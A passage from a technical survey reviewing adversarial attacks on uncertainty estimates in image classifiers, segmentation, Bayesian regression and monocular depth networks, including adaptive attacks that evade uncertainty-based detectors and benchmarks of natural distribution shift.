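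Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the tests to five networks, including two transformers, and to more attacks, including PGD. The average detection accuracy was 89.4%, but untargeted iterative FGSM remained difficult to detect. When PGD made a network return the segmentation of another street scene, large areas of the output had low uncertainty, and the attack was harder to detect than two others with the same target. The equivalent for depth is the attack by Wong and colleagues that replaces one predicted street with another, and nobody has shown that uncertainty reveals it.

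The 89.4% is also optimistic because Maag and colleagues tried 40 thresholds and reported the accuracy at the best one. In practice, an operator has to choose the threshold before the attacks arrive. If half the images are attacked and errors are equally common in both halves, 89.4% accuracy means false alarms on 10.6% of clean images.

These numbers do not carry over directly to depth, because a segmentation network, like any classifier, derives its prediction and its uncertainty from the same class probabilities. But the method would transfer easily. A detector for depth could combine the average variance, the disagreement between networks and the average predicted depth, and learn from examples how they change under attack, so it would not depend on uncertainty always rising.

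Both segmentation studies assume that the attacker does not attack the detector itself. They also measured false alarms only on ordinary images from the same datasets. Fog in a street scene might well change the average entropy as much as an attack does, and a classifier trained only to separate clean images from attacked ones would have no category for foggy images.

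## Experiments in which the attacker also targets the uncertainty

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of a model's uncertainty score as easily as the gradient of its depth prediction, and can estimate the alarm threshold by running the model on ordinary images. A test with a fixed attack therefore measures the detection rate only for attackers who do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it.

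### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attack includes the alarm in its objective. Let E be the depth error, U the image's uncertainty score and τ the alarm threshold. The attacker then looks for a perturbation within the budget that maximises:

E(x′) − λ · max(0, U(x′) − τ)

The weight λ determines how strongly the attack avoids setting off the alarm. The penalty is zero as long as the score stays below τ, so the attacker doesn't have to lower the uncertainty or even keep it constant. If a typical clean image scores 0.20 and the threshold is 0.30, an attack that raises the score to 0.28 incurs no penalty.

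The standard example comes from image classification. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by the variance of Monte Carlo dropout predictions. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught 96% of attacked images with 1% false alarms, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023). Carlini and Wagner tested this detector and nine other detection methods in 2017. Their attack pushed the average of the dropout predictions towards the most likely wrong class. This moved the individual predictions towards the same answer, so their variance fell below the detection threshold. The attack got past the detector 98% of the time, although Ledda and colleagues note that it needed a notably large perturbation.

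The two tests used the same detector and differed only in the attacker's objective. A high detection rate against a fixed attack is therefore poor evidence of security, no matter how many images the test includes.

### Attacks on Bayesian regression

The most direct evidence for regression comes from tables of numbers rather than images. Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian models, which average over many plausible parameter values and return a whole distribution for each prediction. One of their attacks moves the mean of this distribution towards a chosen value. The other changes the input x′ to minimise the mismatch with a complete target distribution π_A:

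KL( π_A ‖ π(y | x′) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and increases as they become more different. Both attacks limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input.

They began with a linear model of two inputs and constant noise variance σ² = 1. Its predictive variance is:

σ² + xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x

The matrix Λ grows with the amount of training data, so the second term, the epistemic part, shrinks. The attack aimed to keep the mean and quadruple the variance. Arce and colleagues expected little effect with 1,000 observations, because almost all the remaining variance was noise, which is the same for every input. They therefore generated a dataset of ten observations and attacked the point (0.43, 0.33), which lies among the training data. A change of length 1 still did not produce the target distribution. Epistemic uncertainty is low near the training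 data, so even doubling the variance would have required moving the input far away from that data.

By a rough calculation, with ten observations and the prior they used, the variance at distance r from the centre of the data is about 1 + r²/11. The attacked point has r = 0.54 and a variance of 1.03. A change of length 1 can increase r to 1.54 and the variance to 1.22. Doubling the variance requires r to be about 3.4, and quadrupling it requires about 5.8. With 700 training points, doubling would require about 26.

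The variance's stability doesn't help the defender, because the attacker can move the mean much more easily. The model's coefficients are −1 and 2, so an input change of length 0.5 can shift the mean by about 1.1, more than one standard deviation of the noise. With 700 training points, the same change alters the variance by less than 0.01 if the input stays near the training data. An alarm based on variance would therefore miss this attack even if the attacker didn't know about the alarm. Arce and colleagues report a larger shift, from −0.5 to 1.9 with a change of about 0.2, but their formula allows a shift of only 0.45 at that length, so this result is doubtful.

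The attack raised the variance more easily when the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98. It then worked even with 1,000 observations, probably because few training points covered combinations in which the two inputs differed. It also shifted the mean, although it was not designed to. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated too, so an image model may have many input directions that few training points cover.

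Arce and colleagues then attacked linear models of wine quality, the heating load of buildings and Californian house prices. In the attack on the mean, the target was twice the average outcome in the training data. In the attack on the distribution, the targets were twice the original mean and four times the original variance.

| Dataset | Distance from target mean, no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | KL divergence from target, no attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
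|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Energy | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

They interpret the falling divergence as evidence that the attack manipulates uncertainty, but the divergence also falls if only the mean moves. For normal distributions, an attack that reached the target mean exactly and left the variance unchanged would give a divergence of ½(ln ¼ + 4 − 1) = 0.81. The housing values are 0.82 and 0.89, so the attack may have changed only the mean. This would be expected from the variance formula, given constant noise and more than 20,000 samples.

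A small Bayesian neural network with three hidden units gives clearer evidence. Arce and colleagues attacked its prediction for one wine with a budget of 0.7, again aiming to double the mean and quadruple the variance. The mean and variance both rose considerably, and the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 went from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

Hiding the model from the attacker protected some models more than others. For the two-input model, an attacker with different training data and a different prior found no successful attack on the variance at any budget. But for the wine network, attackers who did not know the architecture did almost as well as those who did.

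All of these regression attacks on uncertainty try to raise the variance. An attacker trying to evade detection wants a wrong mean with a low variance. These experiments don't test that, although the method would allow it with a narrow target distribution around a false value. The models also assume the same noise variance for every input. A depth network that predicts a separate variance for each pixel gives the attacker another output to change, even for images close to the training data.

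### Lowering uncertainty in classifiers

In classification, attackers have lowered uncertainty with very small perturbations. Ledda and colleagues tested attacks that reduce uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct. One minimises the variance of predictions across dropout passes or ensemble members. Another, the stabilising attack, raises the probability of the class that already has the highest predicted probability. The experiments used 150 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

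Both attacks lowered the uncertainty without reducing accuracy, and the stabilising attack was usually more effective. At the largest budget, the variance across an ensemble of five networks fell to the order of 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout, although both started at similar levels. Ledda and colleagues were surprised to find that ensembles were the least robust method.

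One possible reason is that the attacker knows all five networks in the ensemble and can optimise the perturbation for them, whereas dropout creates new random variants on every pass. The attack optimised over 30 dropout variants, and the evaluation used 100. So although ensemble members may disagree more than dropout passes under a fixed attack, their disagreement can be easier for an attacker to remove.

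Ledda and colleagues also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with other classes, and attacked only the CIFAR-100 images, which were unfamiliar to the models. Without an attack, the models rejected many of the unfamiliar images. As the attack budget grew, they rejected fewer of them and eventually rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

In segmentation on Pascal VOC, with a budget of 2/255, minimising the variance lowered epistemic uncertainty overall but left it high along the outlines of objects. Ledda and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has to change its prediction abruptly there. They then pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, which lowered both kinds of uncertainty across the whole image. A similar attack that assigned a wrong class changed the prediction over a large region but did not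 lower the uncertainty as much. They illustrate this with only two images. Depth also changes abruptly at object outlines, so an attack on the predicted depth of one car might leave high uncertainty around its edge.

### Reversing confidence without changing predictions

An attacker can make a model's uncertainty estimates useless without causing new errors, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021, *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*) lowered a classifier's confidence in its correct predictions and raised it in its wrong ones. Their attack takes one gradient-sign step. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

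The damage appears when a system accepts only confident predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. The table shows results for black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers with ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255), where the attacker computed each perturbation on substitute networks.

| Model | Substitute networks | Average error among accepted predictions, clean | Under attack |
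|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks | Other architectures | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks | ResNet-50 | 6.4% | 27.9% |

When the attacker had white-box access and used the same ε, almost all of EfficientNet's 20% most confident predictions were wrong, although the network still classified 78% of all images correctly. Even SelectiveNet, which learns during training which inputs to reject, was vulnerable. The error of a CIFAR-10 version on the images it accepted rose from 0.7% to 8.3%.

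Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, and larger ensembles more resilient than smaller ones. This result and the seemingly contradictory finding of Ledda and colleagues could both hold, because the experiments measured different things. Galil and El-Yaniv used an ensemble's average class probability as its confidence and compared ensembles with single networks, whereas Ledda and colleagues minimised the disagreement between members and compared ensembles with dropout.

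The attacker needs the true labels, or a good substitute, to decide which predictions to make more confident. Galil and El-Yaniv sketch a version for regression but leave it to future work. It would count predictions as correct if their loss is below some threshold, such as the median, and as wrong otherwise. It would then raise the variance of the correct predictions and lower that of the wrong ones.

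### Ordinary attacks can also lower uncertainty

Sometimes the attacker does not need to target uncertainty. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four classifiers that output a distribution over class probabilities. One of them, EvNet, is an evidential network and so is related to evidential regression. The researchers used PGD to attack only the predicted label, then tried to detect the attacked images by their higher uncertainty.

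The detection score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks attacked images above clean ones. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, random ranking scores about 50 out of 100 and the worst possible ranking about 31. Each attack budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to an image. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 2.3/255.

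| Budget | PostNet | Prior Network | DDNet | EvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.4 | 53.3 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| 0.2 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| 0.5 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 46.3 |
| 1.0 | 32.9 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 46.3 |
| 2.0 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| 4.0 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 42.5 |

On tests with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, PostNet and DDNet came close to the worst possible detection score at the largest perturbation budgets, although Kopetzki and colleagues had expected larger perturbations to be easier to detect. Both models must have assigned almost every attacked image a lower uncertainty than almost every clean one. Flagging images with unusually low uncertainty would have caught these attacks, but an attacker who knew about this check could stop when the uncertainty reached an ordinary value.

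FGSM was easier to detect than PGD for PostNet and DDNet. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can reveal weak attacks. This supports the suspicion that the FGSM results for depth networks overstate how well detection would work.

When the attack targeted the uncertainty itself, the models also lost their ability to recognise unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, DDNet's score fell from 82.8 to 20.8 after the attack added perturbations of length 0.5 to the house-number photographs.

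CLIP, too, became more confident under ordinary attacks, even with a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* proposes retraining the image encoder so that the predicted distribution for an attacked image stays close to that for the clean one, in both its ranking of the classes and the total evidence. Retraining raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0.5% to 30.6%, averaged over 16 datasets, but lowered clean accuracy from 64% to 54%. These attacks target the predicted class, so the results don't show whether the retrained model's uncertainty would withstand a direct attack.

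### Does adversarial training protect the uncertainty?

Adversarial training makes predictions harder to change, and it could also protect the uncertainty. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) examined 23 adversarially trained classifiers. For each image, they searched for the perturbations that gave the lowest and the highest entropy, and called the difference between these two entropies the uncertainty span. An attacker has less control over the uncertainty when the span is smaller.

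For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network that the paper marks as unreliable. The maximum entropy with ten classes is 2.30, so attackers controlled between 15% and 40% of the full range. For ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, they controlled between 20% and 33%.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that existing robust models offer protection without a separate defence for uncertainty. Part of their argument is that adversarial training makes a model less confident. Their analysis of two-class problems gives the confidence after training as:

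α = z − β(2z − 1)

Let z be the true probability of a class and β the strength of the attack during training. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model predicts 0.74. Its entropy before an attack is higher than if it predicted 0.9, so the attacker must reduce it more to reach a given low value.

An operator sets the alarm threshold from the model's own clean images. If adversarial training raises the entropy of every image, the threshold rises too, and an attacker can produce higher entropy without triggering the alarm. The smaller span is therefore more relevant to detection than the higher starting point.

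Protection also varied between models. In a test that mixed CIFAR-10 images with attacked images of unfamiliar classes, the AUROC of five networks fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, while that of a sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35. The unreliable network had the smallest span, 0.15, but its design is known to give misleading gradients, so an attack that follows them may fail even though a successful perturbation exists.

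Other studies found less benefit from adversarial training. Galil and El-Yaniv report that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack, and Kopetzki and colleagues found that it improved the accuracy of predictions under attack but not the detection of attacks. A smaller range of possible entropies can still be wide enough for an attacker to give wrong predictions lower entropy than correct ones. The results on this range also cover only entropy, which Ledda and colleagues treat as aleatoric uncertainty, so they do not show whether adversarial training protects the disagreement between ensemble members.

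### Raising uncertainty on correct predictions

An attacker may instead want the system to reject good inputs. In an underconfidence attack, the perturbation raises the uncertainty of a prediction that may be correct. A robot that stops whenever its depth estimate is uncertain would then stop in front of an empty corridor. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a hospital where an attacker raises the uncertainty of patients' results, causing unnecessary further tests.

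The underconfidence attack on classifiers pushes all class probabilities towards the same value. On several of the CIFAR-10 networks, it split the images into two groups, one whose entropy stayed low and one whose entropy rose sharply. An average would hide this difference, and an attacker could choose only images whose entropy rises.

Raising uncertainty may be easier than lowering it. Arce and colleagues attacked a small Bayesian classifier of handwritten digits, raising the entropy of its predictions on digits and lowering it on letters, which were not in its training data. Changes of length 0.5 raised the entropy on digits so much that entropy became almost useless for telling letters from digits. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but changes of the same length still nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. Kopetzki and colleagues found no consistent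 difference in difficulty between raising and lowering uncertainty, so the difference may depend on the model.

The two kinds of attack call for opposite changes to the threshold. Suppose a clean image scores 0.20 and the alarm sounds at 0.30. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch more attacks on depth, but it would also halve the increase an attacker needs to trigger a false alarm. Adding an alarm for unusually low scores gives an attacker another way to trigger one.

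### From classifiers to depth

The attacks that minimise disagreement carry over most directly, because variance across networks has the same meaning for depths as for class probabilities. For an ensemble with mean predictions μₘ, average μ̄ and a false target depth t:

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − t)² = (μ̄ − t)² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The left side is the average squared distance of the members from the target. The right side separates it into the distance of the ensemble's prediction from the target and the disagreement between members. An attack that minimises the left side therefore targets both terms. This attack plays the same role as Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout and needs no separate term for epistemic uncertainty.

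The attacker needs a different objective for a network that also outputs a variance. The attacker can minimise the likelihood loss for the false depth t, which moves the predicted mean towards t and favours a small variance once the mean is close. This corresponds to choosing a narrow target distribution in the framework of Arce and colleagues.

The stabilising attack has no direct counterpart in depth estimation, because a depth network does not predict a class whose probability the attacker could raise. The fall in CLIP's uncertainty also does not imply that an ordinary attack would lower a depth network's variance, because depth and variance are separate outputs.

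The attack by Galil and El-Yaniv is also more constrained in regression. A classifier's probabilities can change considerably while the predicted label stays the same, whereas almost any perturbation slightly changes a depth network's prediction. An attacker who wants to change only the uncertainty must therefore decide how much change in depth would go unnoticed, perhaps a few centimetres for a nearby wall.

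### The cost of controlling two outputs

Defenders can argue that an attacker who has to evade detection must use part of the perturbation budget to do so, and can therefore cause less error in the predicted depth. This is reasonable, since a detector that attackers can evade could still be useful if evading it limits them to harmless errors.

How much of the increase in depth error an attacker loses by also controlling the uncertainty score depends on c, the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the error and the score. For small changes with a limited Euclidean length, an attacker who keeps the score constant can still achieve a fraction √(1 − c²) of the original increase, which is 80% for c = 0.6 and 44% for c = 0.9. If the gradients are unrelated, the attacker loses almost nothing, because an alarm based on average uncertainty imposes only one condition on tens of thousands of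 input values. An attacker who lets the score rise as far as the threshold loses even less. Checking the uncertainty of every pixel separately would impose many more conditions, but it would probably also cause more false alarms.

Experiments on classifiers suggest that also targeting the uncertainty makes an attack harder, though how much harder varies. Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout needed a large perturbation. Ledda and colleagues explain that the variance rises while the prediction crosses from the correct class to a wrong one, and falls only afterwards. In their experiments, the same attack lowered uncertainty less efficiently at small perturbation budgets than the stabilising attack, which doesn't have to change the class. They found no such trade-off with DUQ, a classifier that measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class centre, because moving an image towards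 the centre of a wrong class both changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty.

None of these experiments measures how much damage an attacker must give up to avoid detection when the target is a regression model. Researchers could measure this by attacking a depth network twice at each budget, once with no restriction and once with the uncertainty score held below a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on clean images. Dividing the restricted attack's depth error by the unrestricted attack's would give the share of the damage that is possible without triggering the alarm. They would need to repeat the attack from several starting points and with different values of λ, since a weak optimiser would make this share look smaller than it is. They would also have to report the errors in metres, because a car may still crash even if the detector limits an attacker to 25 metres of error instead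 of 50.

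## Natural distribution shift and how it differs from attack

In ordinary use, rain, new places and different cameras probably cause far more bad predictions than attackers do. An uncertainty alarm should go off for these conditions too, since a wrong depth estimate is dangerous whatever caused it. Gustafsson and colleagues tested how reliable regression uncertainty estimates are under such shifts on their eight datasets. They included no attacks, but their results show how often an alarm would go off without one.

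### Eight datasets with a built-in shift

Each dataset has between 6,592 and 20,614 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. The two synthetic datasets, Cells and ChairAngle, come in three versions. One has no shift, "Tails" has training images only from the middle of the range of values, and "Gap" has none from the middle.

| Dataset | Value to predict | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
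| Cells | Number of cells | Tails: 50 to 150 cells; Gap: up to 50 or over 150 | 1 to 200 cells |
| ChairAngle | Angle of a chair | Tails: 15° to 75°; Gap: below 30° or above 60° | 0° to 90° |
| AssetWealth | Wealth of a region, from a satellite image | Some African countries | Other African countries |
| VentricularVolume | Volume of a heart chamber | Hearts after contraction | Hearts before contraction, when the chamber is larger |
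| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour area in a brain scan | Randomly chosen scans | Other scans from the same collection |
| SkinLesionPixels | Area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, with different preparation and staining |
| AerialBuildingPixels | Area covered by buildings | Austin and Chicago | Rural West Tyrol in Austria |

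In VentricularVolume, the shift is in the true values, which are larger than in training, although the images come from the same ultrasound collection. In HistologyNucleiPixels, the shift is in the staining, which changes how the tissue looks.

### How they measured coverage

Each method returns an interval from L to U that should contain the true value y for 90% of images. Coverage is the share of test images for which it does:

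Coverage = (number of images with L ≤ y ≤ U) / (number of images)

A longer interval means higher uncertainty. If the intervals grew in step with the errors on unfamiliar images, coverage would stay at about 90%.

Gustafsson and colleagues compared five ways of producing the interval, all based on ResNet34, a convolutional network. A network with a variance output returns μ ± 1.645σ, which contains 90% of a normal distribution. An ensemble of five networks uses the spread of their predictions as σ, and an ensemble of five networks with variance outputs uses the total variance. Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of the interval directly. Conformal prediction puts the same margin around every prediction, so the interval is no wider for an unusual image.

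Before testing, they corrected the intervals of every method on validation images, which came from the same source as the training images. For each validation image they calculated:

E = max(L − y, y − U)

E is positive if the true value lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. With an interval from 90 to 110 cells, a true count of 113 gives E = 3 and a count of 105 gives E = −5. If 90% of the validation images have an E of 2 or less, every interval grows by 2 at each end, so this one becomes 88 to 112. Every method therefore has exactly 90% coverage on the validation images, so a large drop on the test images must come from the shift.

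### How far coverage falls

| Dataset | Conformal | Ensemble | Variance output | Ensemble with variance outputs | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells-Tails | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 52% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 66% | 75% | 69% | 73% | 70% |
| AssetWealth | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
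| VentricularVolume | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. The two ensembles did best overall, but the ensemble with variance outputs had the worst result on HistologyNucleiPixels, where its intervals missed the true value for 45% of images instead of the intended 10%. Results were similar for intervals designed for 80% or 95% coverage.

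The ChairAngle-Tails results suggest that the intervals from four of the five methods missed nearly every angle outside the training range, even though a chair turned to 80° looks much like one turned to 74°. The training angles ran from 15° to 75°, which is two thirds of the test range. If the test angles are evenly spread, and the intervals cover 90% of the angles inside the training range and none outside it, total coverage is 60%. The four methods scored 61% or 62%.

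Coverage fell at every step as Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test values from no shift to the full Cells-Tails version. Across the datasets, coverage was generally worse where the prediction error grew more between validation and test images, though HistologyNucleiPixels was the clearest exception.

### How often the alarm would go off

A drop in coverage means that uncertainty rose too little, but it might still have risen enough to flag the shifted images. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with selective prediction. They set the threshold for each uncertainty score so that it rejected 5% of the validation images, then counted how many test images it rejected. The scores were the predicted variance, the disagreement between ensemble members, and a density score. For the density score, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's internal features of the training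 images and rejected images whose features were rare under this mixture.

The table gives the share of test images rejected, which is also the alarm rate on naturally shifted images.

| Dataset | Predicted variance | Ensemble disagreement | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Cells-Tails | 31% | 25% | 46% |
| Cells-Gap | 3% | 9% | 51% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 8% | 23% | 34% |
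| ChairAngle-Gap | 2% | 23% | 35% |
| AssetWealth | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| VentricularVolume | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 0.1% | 5% | 9% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 29% | 43% | 35% |

On HistologyNucleiPixels, predicted variance flagged 5% of familiar images but only 0.1% of images with the new staining, while the intervals missed the true value four times as often as intended. Some attacks on classifiers also produce wrong predictions with unusually low uncertainty, but nobody designed these images to do so. An operator therefore could not infer an attack from low uncertainty combined with large errors.

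Rejecting uncertain images did not always improve results on the rest. On VentricularVolume, ensemble disagreement rejected 31% of the test images, and coverage on the remaining ones fell from 80% to 76%, so coverage on the rejected images must have been about 87%. Their intervals were probably wide because the ensemble members disagreed, and wide intervals contain the true value more often. Rejection may still have removed the largest errors, but it kept the images on which the model was most overconfident.

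Feature density worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets. On Cells-Tails, it rejected about half the images and raised the coverage of a single network from 54% to 89%. On VentricularVolume, a dataset of real images, it rejected 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Gustafsson and colleagues do not know why and suggest that real images may need better density models. Another possible reason is that synthetic images differ in little besides the value to be predicted, so images outside the training range are easy to recognise. Real images also differ in many ways unrelated to that value, and a density score may respond to those differences instead.

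All of these experiments use small images and predict one number per image. Their results may not carry over to depth maps, where a network can use a large amount of context and return a separate uncertainty for each pixel.

### Uncertainty methods on Depth Anything V2

In *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026) added uncertainty estimates to Depth Anything V2, a current depth model that combines a DINOv2 backbone with a depth decoder. Its developers trained it on synthetic images and a very large number of real photographs labelled by a bigger model. Landgraf and colleagues argue that such models have effectively "seen it all", so it is unclear what should count as an unfamiliar image.

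They fine-tuned the model to predict metres and compared five methods:

- a variance output, trained with the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution;
- a learned confidence score, as a second output beside the depth;
- Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes;
- a sub-ensemble of ten depth heads on one shared backbone;
- test-time augmentation, which compares the predictions for an image with those for its horizontally and vertically flipped copies.

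Full deep ensembles were left out because training each member from random weights would discard what the model had learned from its huge training set. Sub-ensembles keep the pretrained backbone, but their heads may make errors on the same images because they share it.

NYU Depth v2, Cityscapes (German street scenes) and UseGeo (aerial photographs) each have training and test images of the same kind. The fourth dataset, HOPE, which has images of household objects, is the only one with a strong natural shift, because its 49,450 training images are synthetic and its 457 test images are real photographs.

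The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error over the pixels, for the medium-sized backbone. A value of 1 means that ranking the pixels by uncertainty also ranks them by error, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Method | NYU Depth v2 | Cityscapes | UseGeo | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned confidence | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
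| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Landgraf and colleagues recommend the variance output, which performed well on three datasets. It took 25 milliseconds per image, the same as the model without uncertainty, while dropout took 248. On HOPE, the correlation for the variance output was as high as on indoor scenes, so it could still identify difficult pixels after training on synthetic images.

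The results are less favourable on the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), which measures how much more error remains after removing the most uncertain pixels first than after removing those with the largest errors first. For the variance output, AUSE was 19% of the model's RMSE on NYU Depth v2 but 54% on HOPE. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the shift, because the datasets differ in many other ways and there was no test on unseen synthetic HOPE images.

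The near-zero correlations on UseGeo show that uncertainty can fail without any deliberate shift. Landgraf and colleagues attribute the variance output's poor result to the large distances in aerial images, which inflate the loss. That doesn't explain why the other four methods, which don't use this loss, scored only slightly higher and also stayed below 0.1.

Test-time augmentation may itself create a distribution shift. A vertical flip turns a street upside down, and Wong and colleagues found that driving networks can place nearby surfaces at the bottom of the image regardless of what it shows. Disagreement between predictions for the augmented copies could then reflect this bias more than the difficulty of the scene, which might be why the method gave some of the worst uncertainty estimates on Cityscapes.

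An earlier version of the study by Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) used only measures that classify a pixel as uncertain if its uncertainty exceeds the median of its own image. The 2026 version keeps these measures, but their results on HOPE contradict each other. For the medium backbone with a variance output, 62% of all pixels were within 25% of the true depth, but only 50% of the more certain half were. These figures would make the uncertain half more accurate, yet 62% of the inaccurate pixels reportedly lay there. The measures probably cover different sets of pixels.

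None of the measures evaluates how well uncertainty can flag whole images. A median threshold counts half the pixels of every image as uncertain. If the uncertainty doubled at every pixel of the HOPE photographs, these measures and the rank correlation would stay the same, but an alarm based on average uncertainty would probably go off.

### Controlled changes to the scene

Datasets such as HOPE change many things at once. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called PDE that changes one aspect of a scene at a time. It contains 13,693 rendered variations of 38 three-dimensional scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. Because the scenes are computer-generated, the true depth is always known.

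They tested nine depth models, including Depth Anything V2. For each type of change, they calculated the average absolute relative error on the main object and how much this error varied between versions of the same scene (instability). The table gives averages over the nine models. The errors are apparently in per cent.

| Change | Average error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Zooming in or out while moving the camera to keep the object the same size | 1.94 | 0.55 |
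| Rolling the camera around its viewing axis | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Bending or reshaping the object | 1.68 | 0.40 |
| New materials for the whole scene | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| Partly hiding the object behind bars | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Rotating the object | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| New lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |

The visible size of a change to an image is a poor guide to how much it harms a depth model. Rolling the camera only rotates the image, yet it caused the largest average error. Different lighting changes the colour and brightness of many pixels but had little effect on depth accuracy.

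Nugent and colleagues also distinguish a stable error from a stable prediction. If a model places a chair 10 cm too far away in daylight and 10 cm too close in lamplight, the size of its error is the same, but its predictions differ by 20 cm. They therefore measure self-consistency as well, by comparing predictions for the changed scene with those for the original. An operator cannot use this measure as an alarm because the original scene is not available for comparison.

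The errors are small compared with those from attacks. The largest average in the table is less than a quarter above the smallest, whereas Belousov and colleagues found that PGD multiplied the RMSE of a depth model by about twelve. But Nugent and colleagues measure the error after aligning each prediction with the true depths, using a scale and a shift fitted on the object alone. An attack that made everything appear 10% closer would leave this error unchanged, and so would a natural shift that affected only the overall scale. The benchmark therefore probably understates the errors that matter for braking.

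PDE leaves out changes to the image itself. Nugent and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, RoboDepth, covers these changes, including blur, sensor noise, colour changes and added particles. PDE measures only depth errors, so it does not show whether uncertainty rises with them. It would be useful to add a variance output to the same models and record how it responds to each type of change.

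### What a single alarm can tell an operator

If an uncertainty score rises for both attacked and naturally shifted images, an alarm indicates that the prediction may be wrong. To judge the cause, the operator also needs to know how common each kind of image is. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the 5% false-alarm rate, which is a common choice.

| Kind of image | Number | Alarm rate | Alarms |
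|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Naturally shifted | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Clean | 94,900 | 5% | 4,745 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 7,840 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks, but these account for only 1.2% of its 7,840 alarms.

The alarm is much better at detecting unusual images than at distinguishing attacked images from shifted ones. Attacked and shifted images together make up 5.1% of all images but 39% of those that set off the alarm. The alarm hardly helps to tell the two apart, since there are 50 shifted images for every attacked one among all images and still about 32 among those that set it off.

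The 60% alarm rate assumed for shifted images is higher than any that Gustafsson and colleagues measured. For ensemble disagreement, their lowest and highest rates were about 2% and 43%. At those rates, attacks would make up 1.9% and 1.4% of the alarms, respectively. Both shares are low because clean images are so common.

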